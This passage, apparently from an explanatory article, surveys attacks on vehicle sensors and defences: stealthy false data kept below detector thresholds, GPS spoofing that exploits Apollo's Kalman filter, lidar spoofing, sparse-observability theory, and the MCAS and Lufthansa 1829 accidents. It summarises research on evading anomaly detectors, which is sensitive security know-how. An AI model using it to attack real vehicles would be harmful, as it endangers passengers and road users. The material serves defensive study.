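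These proofs cover the worst case, in which the attacker knows the whole model and the complete state of the system at every moment, and has unlimited computing power. They also treat the system as linear, meaning that the effects of two inputs add up, which is not exactly true of real vehicles. Real attackers know less, but Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that noise in real sensors gives them an additional way to hide.

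In practice, the protection is a sensor that the attacker can't reach. If the car in the example also had a camera that measured the gap, the false radar reading and the false message would conflict with the camera's measurement. Quinonez and colleagues make this an explicit condition of their design. They exclude attackers who control every sensor and actuator, and they require at least one combination of sensors and actuators that can reveal the false data.

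### Challenge signals

In a replay attack, the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and later feeds them to the controller while something else is happening to the vehicle. The replayed readings obey the laws of physics because they are real measurements from an earlier time.

The standard defence against replayed sensor readings is a challenge signal, also called watermarking. The controller adds small random changes to its own commands and checks that the readings change accordingly. A car could vary its speed by a few centimetres per second in a secret pattern, then look for that pattern in the measured gap to the vehicle ahead. The pattern will appear in live readings but not in an earlier recording.

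Earlier researchers had shown that challenge signals can expose replay attacks. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that such signals do nothing about undetectable attacks. In a linear system, the readings are the sum of two parts:

y(attack and challenge) = y(attack) + y(challenge)

If the attacker adds something to the live readings instead of replacing them, the response to the challenge arrives intact. Subtracting that response leaves the same readings as there would have been without the challenge, so an attack that was undetectable before is still undetectable, even if the attacker doesn't know the challenge signal.

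The same reasoning applies to the drift of five centimetres per step. If it is added to live positions, the random pattern remains intact in the readings. Challenge signals also make the vehicle move in ways that nobody asked for. Weak signals disturb the ride less, but their effect takes longer to detect in the noise.

### Control invariants and their thresholds

If attackers exploit a detector's tolerance for prediction error, a more accurate prediction should leave them less to exploit. Detectors that use physical invariants are based on this idea. In a survey of the approach, Akowuah and Kong define these invariants as properties that a physical system always has.

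Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) presented an early detector of this kind for drones and small ground vehicles in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*. They modelled each vehicle's physical properties, its control algorithm and the laws of motion to derive rules they called control invariants, then inserted a check based on these rules into the control program. On eleven vehicles, the check detected false sensor readings, false signals to the actuators and altered settings, using very little computing power.

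Those tests covered common attacks. In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) studied what attackers could do if they knew about the detector and tried to stay below its threshold. They used a real drone, a real rover, a simulated drone and a simulated rover, and protected them with two detectors, one based on control invariants and the other on an extended Kalman filter, a version of the filter for nonlinear systems.

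Both detectors added up the error over a window of about two seconds, compared the total with a threshold, and then reset the total to zero. The thresholds were high because wind, friction and sensor noise cause large errors even when nobody is interfering. For the real drone's heading, they were 60 degrees with control invariants and 45 degrees with the filter.

The attacks stayed below these thresholds and still pushed the vehicles far off course. On a 50-metre flight, the real drone strayed 11 metres with control invariants as the detector and 8 metres with both detectors running. The rover strayed 9 metres on a 36-metre trip with both running. In simulation, a drone on a 5-kilometre flight strayed more than 100 metres. Delaying the sensor data instead of falsifying it made the drones' missions about 30% longer and the rovers' more than 50% longer.

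The detectors were weakest when a drone switched flight modes. The detectors' models predicted the drone's angles poorly as it began to land, so the thresholds had to allow for large errors at that moment. In simulation, Dash and colleagues used this margin to crash a drone during landing.

The attackers' code in this experiment ran on the vehicle itself, which gave them much more control over the readings than somebody with a transmitter at the roadside would have. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much error the thresholds let through than of how easy such an attack would be. Tightening the thresholds to the limits that Choi and colleagues had used for another drone, 5.6 degrees over 1.8 seconds, cut the simulated deviation on a 50-metre flight to 4 metres. Dash and colleagues warn that thresholds this small can cause many false alarms, and suggest thresholds that change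 with the mode of flight.

### A better model of the vehicle

Quinonez and colleagues designed SAVIOR to reduce the margin without adding false alarms. Choi and colleagues had described vehicles with linear equations, which only approximate the motion of a drone that tilts and turns. SAVIOR uses the twelve nonlinear equations of a quadcopter's motion. Seven numbers in them, such as mass and propeller thrust, differ from drone to drone, and the program learns these from recorded flights. SAVIOR also replaces the fixed time window with a cumulative sum, so an attacker can't exploit the window's resets.

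The SAVIOR paper compares its method with its own version of the older design, a linear model with a three-second window. When both were set to catch nearly all attacks on a drone, SAVIOR had a false-alarm rate below 2%, compared with about 40% for the older design. SAVIOR detected a false satellite position after 0.2 seconds. On a small car that followed a painted line, it detected a false camera image after 0.1 seconds.

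Detection rates cannot measure stealthy attacks, which by definition raise no alarm. Quinonez and colleagues therefore measured how far an attacker could push the vehicle in 35 seconds without being caught, and plotted this against the average time between false alarms. This is a better test than a detection rate because it assumes the worst attacker and shows how many false alarms a designer must accept to limit the damage. SAVIOR did better here too. In one simulated attack on the altitude reading, the drone crashed under the older detector. Under SAVIOR, its altitude changed only slightly, and it recovered when the attack ended after 20 seconds.

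The comparison is limited because the same team built both systems and the real flights took place in little wind. In simulation, a sudden gust set off false alarms because the model didn't account for wind. Adding a wind sensor to the model stopped them, but that sensor can also go wrong. The extra computing took only about 5% of the drone's processor time.

### When one sensor takes over

Self-driving cars usually find their position by combining several sensors, a method called sensor fusion. Satellite navigation gives a position on the map, lidar matches the surroundings to a stored map, and motion sensors track the car's movement between readings. Many researchers expected sensor fusion to defeat satellite spoofing, since the false position would be only one input among several.

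Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian ships in Russia from 2016 on. To find out whether fusion protects a car, they tested the positioning program of Baidu Apollo, which was already driving taxis in China. The program uses a Kalman filter with a chi-square test to reject outliers, and its normal error is about 5 centimetres.

Sensor fusion usually limited the position error that spoofing could cause. Shen and colleagues looked for the largest possible error at each point of a recorded drive, and in 71% of cases it was less than 50 centimetres. A car needs an error of over 90 centimetres to leave the road and 2.4 metres to enter the opposite lane. In a few cases, however, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. The false satellite position had become the dominant input, and the filter began to reject the others. Shen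 and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

It happened when the filter's estimate was unusually uncertain, for instance because of sensor noise. If P is the variance of the predicted position and R is the variance of the satellite reading, the gain, which is the weight the filter gives each reading, is K = P ÷ (P + R). The chi-square test divides the squared residual by P + R. So when P grows, the filter gives each reading more weight and the test also accepts larger residuals.

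Suppose a satellite receiver has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If the predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the test accepts residuals up to 0.44 metres and the gain is 0.2, so one false reading can shift the estimate by about 0.09 metres. If the prediction's standard deviation rises to 0.5 metres, the test accepts residuals up to 1.06 metres and the gain is 0.86, so one false reading can shift the estimate by 0.91 metres, about ten times as much. The correct lidar position then looks like an outlier, much as the one working sensor did on the A320 near Perpignan.

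Shen and colleagues then built an attack that waited for such moments and tested it on six recorded drives. Given two minutes and the best settings, it produced an error large enough to leave the road in at least 97% of attempts on every recording, and an error large enough to enter the opposite lane in at least 91.3%. It produced these errors in less than 35 seconds on average. A real attacker would have to choose the settings in advance, which lowered the rates to 84.2% and 80.7%.

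These tests fed false positions and recorded data into software, so no car left a road. When Shen and colleagues accounted for the car steering in response, the attack's success rates changed by less than 4%. They also assumed an attacker who follows the car and tracks its position accurately. Within those limits, the result is serious, because in systems like this one the rest of the software looks for obstacles and relies on the positioning program to detect that the car is leaving its lane. A driver watching the road would have a good chance of noticing.

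### Lidar and moving cars

Lidar spoofing can make a nonexistent car appear or hide a real one. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, say it is possible but depends heavily on both the attacker's and the target's equipment. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable fingerprint, which makes false returns easier to reject. Researchers have since found attacks on some of these newer models.

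Spoofing a lidar is harder when the target is moving, because the false returns have to keep arriving from the right direction at the right time. The software that tracks other cars tolerates an occasional miss, so a single wrong frame usually has no effect. To make a real car disappear, an attacker has to hide it in frame after frame while both vehicles move. Nearby objects are the hardest to fake or hide, since they return so many points. Fog and heavy rain interfere with the attack as well as with the lidar.

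Several defences use physical checks to look for false objects that are inconsistent with the laws of motion or of light, such as those that flicker, jump or cast no shadow in the lidar data. These checks are least useful against an attacker who can keep the false object steady and make it move like a real car.

### Testing parts and testing vehicles

Zhang and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or positioning and found that researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. The other 55 may work on a complete vehicle, but the published experiments don't show that they do. If an attack removes a car from the lidar data but the camera still detects the car, the vehicle may brake as usual.

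Features that weren't designed for security can also stop an attack. Apollo smooths the paths of other vehicles before predicting where they will go, and makes no prediction for those that are hardly moving. One published attack made a prediction program expect a parked car to pull out, but Zhang and colleagues note that Apollo would not have made a prediction for that car.

Testing parts separately can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues ran three small experiments on recorded driving data, using separate programs to detect other vehicles, track them and predict their movements. In one, they delayed the lidar data by a second, and the combined camera and lidar system missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In another, they switched the label of a nearby car between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracking program dropped the car's history, which left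 the prediction program with too little data to forecast its path. In the third, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's estimated position caused the prediction program to forecast that another car would accelerate towards it.

A residual test on any one sensor could easily miss errors like these, because the delayed lidar readings were all genuine and the wrong label was not a measurement of position or speed. A detector would have to compare times and labels as well as distances.

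Xiao and colleagues, working from the hardware side, similarly conclude that feedback control, sensor fusion and intelligent perception each help against attacks on sensors, but that none is a complete defence. Zhang and colleagues' survey leaves out two important cases: false messages between vehicles, and cars in which a single neural network handles everything from the camera image to the steering. Their own three experiments stop at the prediction, so they don't show whether a real car would have braked, swerved or carried on.

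## Working out which sensor is wrong

A residual test shows that readings conflict, but the vehicle still has to work out which of them is false. Suppose one position sensor puts a car 100 metres along the road and another puts it at 130 metres. If a third sensor reads 101 metres and at most one of the three is wrong, the false reading must be 130. If two may be wrong, 130 could be correct, because the sensors reading 100 and 101 could share an error.

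Detecting an error takes fewer sensors than identifying its source. If up to s sensors may be wrong, s + 1 are enough to guarantee that the readings conflict whenever one of them is far off, while a majority vote needs 2s + 1. Vehicles whose sensors measure different quantities need a more general rule.

### Observability with sensors removed

A system is observable if its readings over a period of time, together with the known commands, are enough to determine its state. For a car on a straight road, the state is its position and speed. A position sensor alone makes this car observable, because two readings a tenth of a second apart also give the speed. A speed sensor alone is not enough, because its readings give the distance the car has travelled but not where it started.

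In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) call a system s-sparse observable if it remains observable no matter which s sensors are removed. A car with two position sensors and one speed sensor is 1-sparse observable, because any two of the three include a position sensor. It is not 2-sparse observable, because removing both position sensors leaves only the speed sensor. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the definition to nonlinear systems.

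This definition makes the difference between detection and identification exact, at least for linear systems without noise. According to *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024), software can detect any attack on up to s sensors if and only if the system is s-sparse observable. It can recover the true state only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

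Suppose the car with two position sensors and a speed sensor has position readings of 100 and 130 metres, both rising by 2.5 metres every tenth of a second, and a speed reading of 25 m/s. The positions conflict, but the speed matches the rate at which both are rising, so the driver or the system can't use it to work out which position sensor is wrong. Replacing the speed sensor with a third position sensor would make this possible.

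A cruder error would be easier to trace. If the second position sensor had frozen at 130 metres, its readings would imply a speed of zero and contradict the speed sensor. The speed sensor and the first position sensor would still agree, so if at most one sensor were wrong, it would have to be the frozen one. The 2s condition covers the worst case, in which the false readings change just as they would for a real car.

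### Why recovery needs twice as many removals

The proof compares two states that explain the same data. Let Y be all the readings over a period, after subtracting the effect of the known commands. If x is the state at the start of the period, then

Y = O x + E

The matrix O gives the readings that each starting state would produce if every sensor worked. E contains the errors, which are zero for every correct sensor. Now suppose that a different state x′ also explains the readings, with other errors E′, and that each explanation needs at most s false sensors. Then

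O x + E = O x′ + E′, and so O (x − x′) = E′ − E

The right-hand side can be nonzero for at most 2s sensors, s from each explanation. The other sensors would give the same readings for x as for x′. If the system is observable from those sensors alone, their readings determine the state, so x and x′ must be equal.

The converse also holds. If removing some set of 2s sensors makes the system unobservable, the remaining sensors cannot distinguish between two different states, x and x′. An attacker can take over half of the 2s sensors and make them report the readings for x′ when the vehicle is in x. The data would be the same if the vehicle were in x′ and the other half were reporting false readings. In the car, each half is one of the two position sensors.

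Shoukry and Tabuada point out that no method can therefore guarantee recovery once half or more of the sensors are false. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) had already given an equivalent condition and shown that almost all linear systems can tolerate any number of false sensors below half. It also showed that once there are as many time steps as state variables, further readings don't increase the number of false sensors that the system can tolerate.

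"Almost all" is a mathematical term here, meaning that a system with randomly chosen equations would have this property. A vehicle may not, because its sensors typically measure only one or two quantities each. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) models a drone with eight sensor measurements, two of position and two of velocity in each of two directions. A random system with eight sensors could tolerate three false ones. The drone isn't guaranteed to recover from even one, because without the two position measurements for one direction, its position in that direction can't be determined.

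### Keeping every plausible state

When several states fit the readings, software could pick the one that requires the fewest false sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this rule finds the true state whenever recovery is possible, but it can pick the wrong state when recovery isn't possible. On the A320 near Perpignan, the rule would have pointed to one false sensor when there were two.

The alternative is to keep every plausible state, meaning every state that fits the readings if some permitted set of sensors is assumed to be wrong. Software that allowed for two false sensors on that A320 would have kept both angles. How many states remain depends on sparse observability:

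| The system is | Plausible states with up to s false sensors |
|---|---|
| 2s-sparse observable | only the true one |
| s-sparse observable | a finite number |
| not s-sparse observable | possibly infinitely many |

To construct the set, the software goes through every way of choosing which sensors to trust. With p sensors, of which up to s may be false, it trusts p − s at a time and ignores the rest. For each choice, it looks for a starting state that fits all the trusted readings over the last few time steps. If there is none, it discards that choice. Otherwise it uses the equations of motion and the recorded commands to work out where the vehicle would be now. In the car, with one false sensor allowed, there are three choices:

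| Trusted sensors | State that fits |
|---|---|
| First position sensor and speed sensor | 100 m, 25 m/s |
| Second position sensor and speed sensor | 130 m, 25 m/s |
| Both position sensors | none |

Real readings contain noise, so the trusted sensors almost never fit a single state perfectly. Tan and colleagues assume a known bound on the noise. For each choice of trusted sensors, the program finds the state that minimizes the largest mismatch with any of their readings, and discards the choice if that mismatch exceeds the bound.

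In an example with three position readings of 100, 101 and 130 metres, one sensor is false and noise shifts the other readings by at most two metres. The position that best fits 100 and 101 is 100.5, which is 0.5 metres from each reading, so the program keeps that pair. The best fit for 100 and 130 is 115, which is 15 metres from each, so the program rejects that pair. It rejects 101 and 130 for the same reason.

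The program then expands the surviving point into a small region, because nearby positions would also fit. It adds the mismatch to the noise bound, which gives 2.5 metres on either side of 100.5, or 98 to 103 metres. This region is slightly too large, since only positions from 99 to 102 are within two metres of both readings, but it is quick to compute and leaves out no plausible position. If the third sensor had read 103 instead of 130, all three pairs would have passed and the program could not have identified the false sensor, but that sensor's error would have been small.

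This resembles Marzullo's vote with intervals, except that the regions stay separate. If two sensors, each accurate to within 2 metres, place a car at 100 and 130 metres, and one may be wrong, Marzullo's method would return everything from 98 to 132 metres, including positions in the middle that neither sensor supports. The plausible states are 98 to 102 and 128 to 132. A car that has to stop before a junction at 125 metres therefore either has at least 23 metres left or has already passed the junction.

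In a simulation, Tan and colleagues falsified three of eight sensors on a vehicle that moves in a plane. Like the drone, it had a pair of sensors for each of x-position, x-velocity, y-position and y-velocity. One sensor was false in every pair except the one for y-velocity. The 56 ways to choose five trusted sensors yielded four plausible states, and the readings could not show which was true. All four had the same y-velocity, so that value was still certain.

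The attacker would have caused more confusion with fewer false readings. If the software allows for three false sensors, both x-position sensors could be wrong, and the vehicle could be anywhere along that axis. In the simulation, the contradictions ruled this out. Three pairs of sensors disagreed, so at least one sensor in each pair had to be false, which accounted for all three allowed. If all eight readings had been correct, there would have been no contradictions to rule out two false x-position sensors, and infinitely many states would have been plausible. Allowing for too many false sensors therefore leaves the vehicle's position uncertain even when every reading is correct.

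A vehicle can sometimes act safely without narrowing the plausible states down to one. Tan and colleagues pass all of them to a safety filter, which looks for a command that is safe in every state.

### The cost of trying every subset

The number of subsets is p! ÷ ((p − s)! s!), which grows quickly:

| Sensors | False sensors allowed for | Subsets to try |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 120 |
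| 20 | 6 | 38,760 |
| 30 | 9 | 14,307,150 |

A drone that repeats the calculation 20 times a second can easily check eight subsets each time, but it would struggle with 14 million. A better search algorithm probably can't eliminate this difficulty. Mao, Mitra and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) that recovering the state is NP-hard, which means that no method is fast for every system unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Checking whether a design is s-sparse observable is hard in a similar sense.

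The problem is easier for many particular systems. Mao and colleagues split a system's motion into components, each of which grows, fades or oscillates at its own rate (its eigenvalue). Every sensor that can measure a component on its own gives an estimate of it. If at least 2s + 1 sensors can do so for each component, a majority vote on each one recovers the whole state without going through the subsets.

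In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (February 2025), Tan, Ong and colleagues extended this method to cases where most of the sensors measuring a component may be false. Their test system had 11 sensors, five of them false, and nine sensors could measure each of the four components. At least four of those nine had to be correct, so the true value always received at least four votes. The program kept every value with four or more votes. Nine votes allow at most two such values per component, which leaves at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations to check, compared with 462 subsets of sensors.

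The number of combinations still doubles with each added component, and 20 components would give more than a million. The faster version therefore avoids listing the states by adding up the worst surviving value of each component for each limit the vehicle must respect. The result covers every plausible state, but it may also cover combinations that would require more than five false sensors, so the vehicle can be more cautious than necessary.

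In the simulation with 11 sensors, the exact and faster calculations each kept the system inside its permitted region, which it left when unprotected. The faster calculation kept a larger margin and changed the commands somewhat more. Tan and colleagues also measured running times on randomly generated systems and confirmed that the exact methods slow down sharply as sensors or components increase.

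The correct sensors in these tests had no noise. The method also needs enough sensors that can each measure a component on their own, and the drone model with eight measurements doesn't have them. The drone's motion follows identical equations in both directions, so the two directions share the same rates, and no single position or velocity sensor covers both. A designer could probably get around this by treating the directions separately.

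### Comparing controllers instead of states

For some vehicles, designers can avoid reconstructing the state. Huisman, Murguia and colleagues did this in *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (2025) for cars that follow each other closely and exchange data by radio. The car ahead sends both its actual acceleration and the acceleration its controller has requested. These are different quantities, so the following car can't apply voting to them directly. Huisman and colleagues wrote two versions of the following car's controller, one for each quantity, that compute the same command when the data are correct.

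With two copies of each quantity, the car runs four controllers side by side. If one command differs from the other three, its input is false, and the car uses one of the other commands. In a ten-second simulation, the attacker switched between the four signals without affecting the command the car carried out. Fawzi and colleagues had assumed that the set of false sensors stays the same, reasoning that taking over a sensor is slow and an attacker would not give one up.

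The design allows such switching only if no more than one of the four signals is false at a time. The car also needs three independent measurements of its own speed and three of the gap ahead. A more serious practical problem is that the design checks whether the commands are exactly equal, which they would never be with noisy sensors. Huisman and colleagues warn that noise could make the car switch rapidly between controllers and become unstable, and they leave the problem to later work.

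### Estimating which sensor is probably false

A set of plausible states does not show which state is most likely. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, April 2026) presents a method that calculates the probability that each sensor's readings are false and updates it whenever new data arrive.

The test system is a cart that balances a pole. A wheel sensor measures the cart's position and velocity, a camera measures its position and the pole's angle, and a motion sensor measures the cart's acceleration and how fast the pole is turning. Software combines these measurements into estimates of position, velocity, angle and turning rate, and a cumulative-sum detector checks each estimate. A position alert could come from a fault in the wheel sensor or the camera. If the velocity estimate also triggers an alert but the angle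 estimate does not, the wheel sensor is the most likely cause.

Bayes' rule turns this reasoning into numbers:

P(false | alerts) = P(false) × P(alerts | false) ÷ P(alerts)

Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of being false before any alerts, and the detector raises a false alarm 5% of the time and misses an error 30% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that the angle depends only on the camera and the turning rate only on the motion sensor. After alerts about position and velocity but not angle or turning rate, the probability that the wheel sensor is false rises from 1% to about 65%, while the probabilities for the camera and the motion sensor stay below 2%. A second identical set of alerts would raise the wheel sensor's probability above 99% if it were independent evidence. But a cumulative sum that has just crossed its threshold is likely to be above it at the next step too, so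 the method uses alert probabilities that depend on whether there was an alert at the previous step.

When a sensor becomes too suspect, the software switches it off. By then its false readings have distorted the estimated state, so the software goes back to a stored earlier estimate and recalculates everything since then without that sensor.

If the alerts leave doubt about a sensor, the software can also choose a command that helps test it. It predicts the next readings twice, once using all the sensors and once using all but the suspect one. The difference between the predictions has the form F + G u, where u is the command. The software picks the command that makes this difference largest relative to the noise, while keeping the vehicle within safe limits under both predictions. It then checks which prediction is closer to the next readings.

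Such probing works only if the effect of a command depends on the state. A push on the cart moves the pole differently at different angles, so G is not zero. In a linear system, the same push has the same effect in every state, so G is zero and probing reveals nothing. Pasqualetti and colleagues' result about challenge signals holds for the same reason.

Andersson and Dán ran 50 simulations of each attack and counted a failure whenever the pole fell. They compared their method with an undefended controller, three filters that give less weight to outlying readings, and a controller that ignored all sensors after an alarm and relied on predictions. Some of these alternatives never failed when the wheel sensor gave false readings for only half a second, but they failed every time in the longer attacks because their predictions became inaccurate. The new method failed much less often because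 it could keep using the sensors that still appeared reliable, and it did not worsen control when there was no attack.

A version that never probed did almost as well against one false sensor but fell further behind when several were false. In one test, the attack on the wheel sensor ended while an attack on the motion sensor continued. Without probing, the software took longer to rule out the wheel sensor, because either sensor could still have been causing the velocity alerts.

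The attacks in these tests were constant errors, large enough for the detector to notice. This method would have much more trouble with a stealthy attack, because it treats the absence of alerts as evidence that the sensors are sound. With the numbers above, each step without an alert cuts the odds that the wheel sensor is false to about a tenth of their previous value. An attacker who stays below the detector's threshold would raise the software's estimate that the false sensor is sound. Probing might expose the attack, but in the tests the software probed only when the probability that a sensor was false lay between 50% and 59%. The probability for a sensor that causes no alerts is unlikely to fall in that range.

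The detector's false-alarm rate is easy to measure in normal operation, but its rate of missed attacks is hard to measure, and the 30% used in the tests was an assumption. The method also assumes that the attacker can't alter the commands and that each sensor is attacked independently. Andersson and Dán defend the independence assumption by arguing that a powerful attacker could target any sensor, but such an attacker could also choose two sensors that confirm each other. A common-mode failure, such as the frozen sensors near Perpignan, would also violate it.

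## Fixed priority for the machine or the human

Sometimes a vehicle must carry out a command even though nothing on board can show which of two plausible states is true. Designers can decide in advance whose command it follows by giving either the human or the machine fixed priority in a given condition. One vehicle can have different rules for different conditions. On an Airbus A320, for example, the computers normally prevail when the aircraft is close to a stall, but the pilots decide where it flies.

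A fixed rule is quick and easy to test. Chen and Shin object that engineers would need a priority for every abnormal situation, and nobody knows all of those situations beforehand.

### An argument for each side

The argument for letting the machine prevail has three premises:

1. In this condition, human error is the greater danger.
2. The reading that triggers the machine is true.
3. If the reading is false after all, the human can cancel the machine's action in time.

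In any single event, either the second or the third premise is enough, because a true reading doesn't need to be cancelled. But a pilot who can cancel a false activation can also cancel a correct one, so the easier it is to cancel, the less the machine protects against human error.

In support of the first premise, Chen and Shin cite an estimate that drivers cause up to 95% of car accidents. The figure shows that human error is common, but it leaves out the accidents that drivers prevent, including any that a misled machine would have caused. A fairer test compares rates. Priority for the machine reduces accidents if

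a > b × c

where a is how often the machine prevents an accident that the human would have caused, b is how often it acts on a false reading, and c is the share of those false activations that end in an accident. Suppose that in ten million flights a protection would prevent two crashes and activate falsely ten times. It is then worth having only if pilots cancel more than eight of the ten. (These numbers are made up.)

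The argument for letting the human prevail also has three premises:

1. The human knows more about the situation than the machine does.
2. The human is able and well-meaning.
3. The human has time to act.

All three conditions have to hold at once here. A pilot who fully understands the problem but has only two seconds left can do little about it.

### MCAS on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessor, so that pilots would not need simulator training for the new model. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. When the angle-of-attack reading was too high, it pushed the nose down by turning the whole tailplane up to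 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but it could activate again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped automatic nose-down trim, but MCAS bypassed that safeguard. The tailplane could also overpower the elevators, which the pilot moves by pulling the column.

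So the design did not check whether the reading was true and depended on the pilots to cancel a false activation. Boeing assumed they would react within three seconds, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted this assumption. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor, which mechanics had fitted the day before, was wrong by 21 degrees. The computers also use this angle to correct airspeed and altitude, so the captain's display disagreed with the first officer's on both. The captain's control column shook for most of the flight to warn of a stall. The crew started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds, a natural response to the messages, but it did not address the tailplane.

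After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept trimming it back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing everyone on board.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same bad sensor the evening before. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but they did not mention the stall warning or the trim switches when they reported the defects.

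On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. This crew recognised the trim problem and switched off the electric trim, as Boeing had advised after the Lion Air crash. By then the tailplane was far out of position, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tailplane back with the hand wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and about half a minute later the aircraft hit the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

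MCAS therefore acted on a false reading on three flights, and the pilots stopped it in time on one of them.

### What the investigators dispute

The Indonesian final report on Lion Air 610 lists nine contributing factors, including dependence on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

The Ethiopian final report is more controversial. Ethiopian investigators blamed a defective sensor for triggering MCAS and suggested that the crew could not have recovered, FlightGlobal reports. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, agrees that MCAS contributed but argues that an object, most likely a bird, broke off the sensor's vane and that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. It also points out that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash.

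France's investigators, the BEA (2023), accept the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but criticize the analysis of the crew's performance, particularly between the loss of the vane and the first MCAS activation. Both agencies also complain that the Ethiopian report ignored or suppressed information from the flight recorders, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

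Whether a bird or a defect disabled the sensor matters little to the argument for machine priority, because MCAS acted on the reading either way. The dispute about recovery matters more. If the NTSB is right, the Ethiopian crew could have cancelled the false activation. But the design depended on crews doing so reliably amid several misleading warnings, and they succeeded on only one of three flights, which is far from reliable, though the sample is very small.

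### The 2020 redesign

In November 2020 the FAA approved a new version of MCAS. It compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it can no longer move the tailplane further than the pilots can counteract by pulling the column.

Comparing two sensors makes it more likely that the reading that triggers MCAS is true, and would have kept MCAS off on both accident flights. The comparison would not help if both sensors were wrong by the same amount, as two were on the A320 near Perpignan. The other changes cover such cases. MCAS would still push the nose down, but only once, and the pilots could pull it up again.

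Chen and Shin object that this gives priority back to the pilot. They argue that MCAS existed to prevent stalls caused by human mistakes, which it cannot do if it never overrides the pilot.

Regulators accepted the change mainly because the aircraft did not need MCAS very much. In 2020, American, Canadian and European authorities evaluated test flights with MCAS switched off, and the results suggested that the aircraft might have met certification standards without it. A manager at Canada's regulator had already proposed considering the removal of MCAS. If losing MCAS does little harm, switching it off whenever the sensors disagree is a sensible default. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had originally set out to avoid.

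The objection's force against the 737 MAX redesign depends on whether MCAS was meant to prevent stalls. Boeing has always denied that it was an anti-stall system and describes it as a handling aid. An international panel of regulators thought it might count as stall protection, depending on how the aircraft behaved without it. The test flights support Boeing's description, so the redesign probably gave up little protection. The objection is stronger for aircraft whose computers are meant to stop a pilot from stalling.

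### Lufthansa 1829

Airbus aircraft have such a protection. Lufthansa flight 1829, the A321 on which two stuck sensors outvoted a good third one, shows what the protection can do when it receives false data. The flight left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency, describes what happened.

During the climb, two sensors froze with their readings stuck at about 4.5 degrees. For seven minutes this did no harm, because 4.5 degrees was an acceptable angle. But the angle at which the protection acts falls as the aircraft speeds up, and at 67.5% of the speed of sound it had dropped to 4.2 degrees. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection immediately became active and lowered the nose.

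The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the captain took over, pulled the stick fully back, and levelled off at 27,000 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet. The computers calculate with the first two sensors as long as they accept both. They rejected the correct third sensor only a minute after the descent began, so that rejection did not start the descent.

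The captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back for almost an hour. Technicians on the ground eventually suspected that the first two sensors had frozen and suggested switching off the second data unit. The computers then reverted to simpler control rules without the stall protection, and the aircraft flew normally.

The crew could resist the protection because pulling the stick fully back allows a somewhat larger angle, 5.8 degrees at that speed. This upper limit also falls as speed rises. A month later, Airbus warned airlines that in such a case even full back stick might not stop the nose from dropping, and told crews to switch off two of the three data units if it happened.

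That gave the human a way to override the machine, but Airbus' *Overspeed event with crew take-over and OEB49 application* counts six cases in which pilots followed the procedure when they should not have, and none in which they needed it. In one, an A340 lost 41 knots of tailwind in 14 seconds and flew too fast. The crew raised the nose sharply, misread the display, and switched off two healthy units. This disconnected the automatic thrust while the engines were idling, and the aircraft climbed for 32 seconds, losing speed, until the stall warning sounded.

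Airbus reports one false activation, Lufthansa 1829, in over 300 million flight hours with that sensor installation, and one other on an A330 with different cover plates. The count apparently excludes the Qantas A330 of 2008, where the false values were spikes and no sensor was stuck. Even with that flight included, false activations are extremely rare, so the protection is worth having even if it prevents only a few crashes in hundreds of millions of hours. Airbus therefore kept the machine's priority and added sensors that are less likely to freeze, a better test for stuck values, and a separate watchdog that switches the protection off when it contradicts how the aircraft is actually moving.

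Such a contradiction follows from simple geometry. With the wings roughly level,

angle of attack ≈ pitch angle − climb angle

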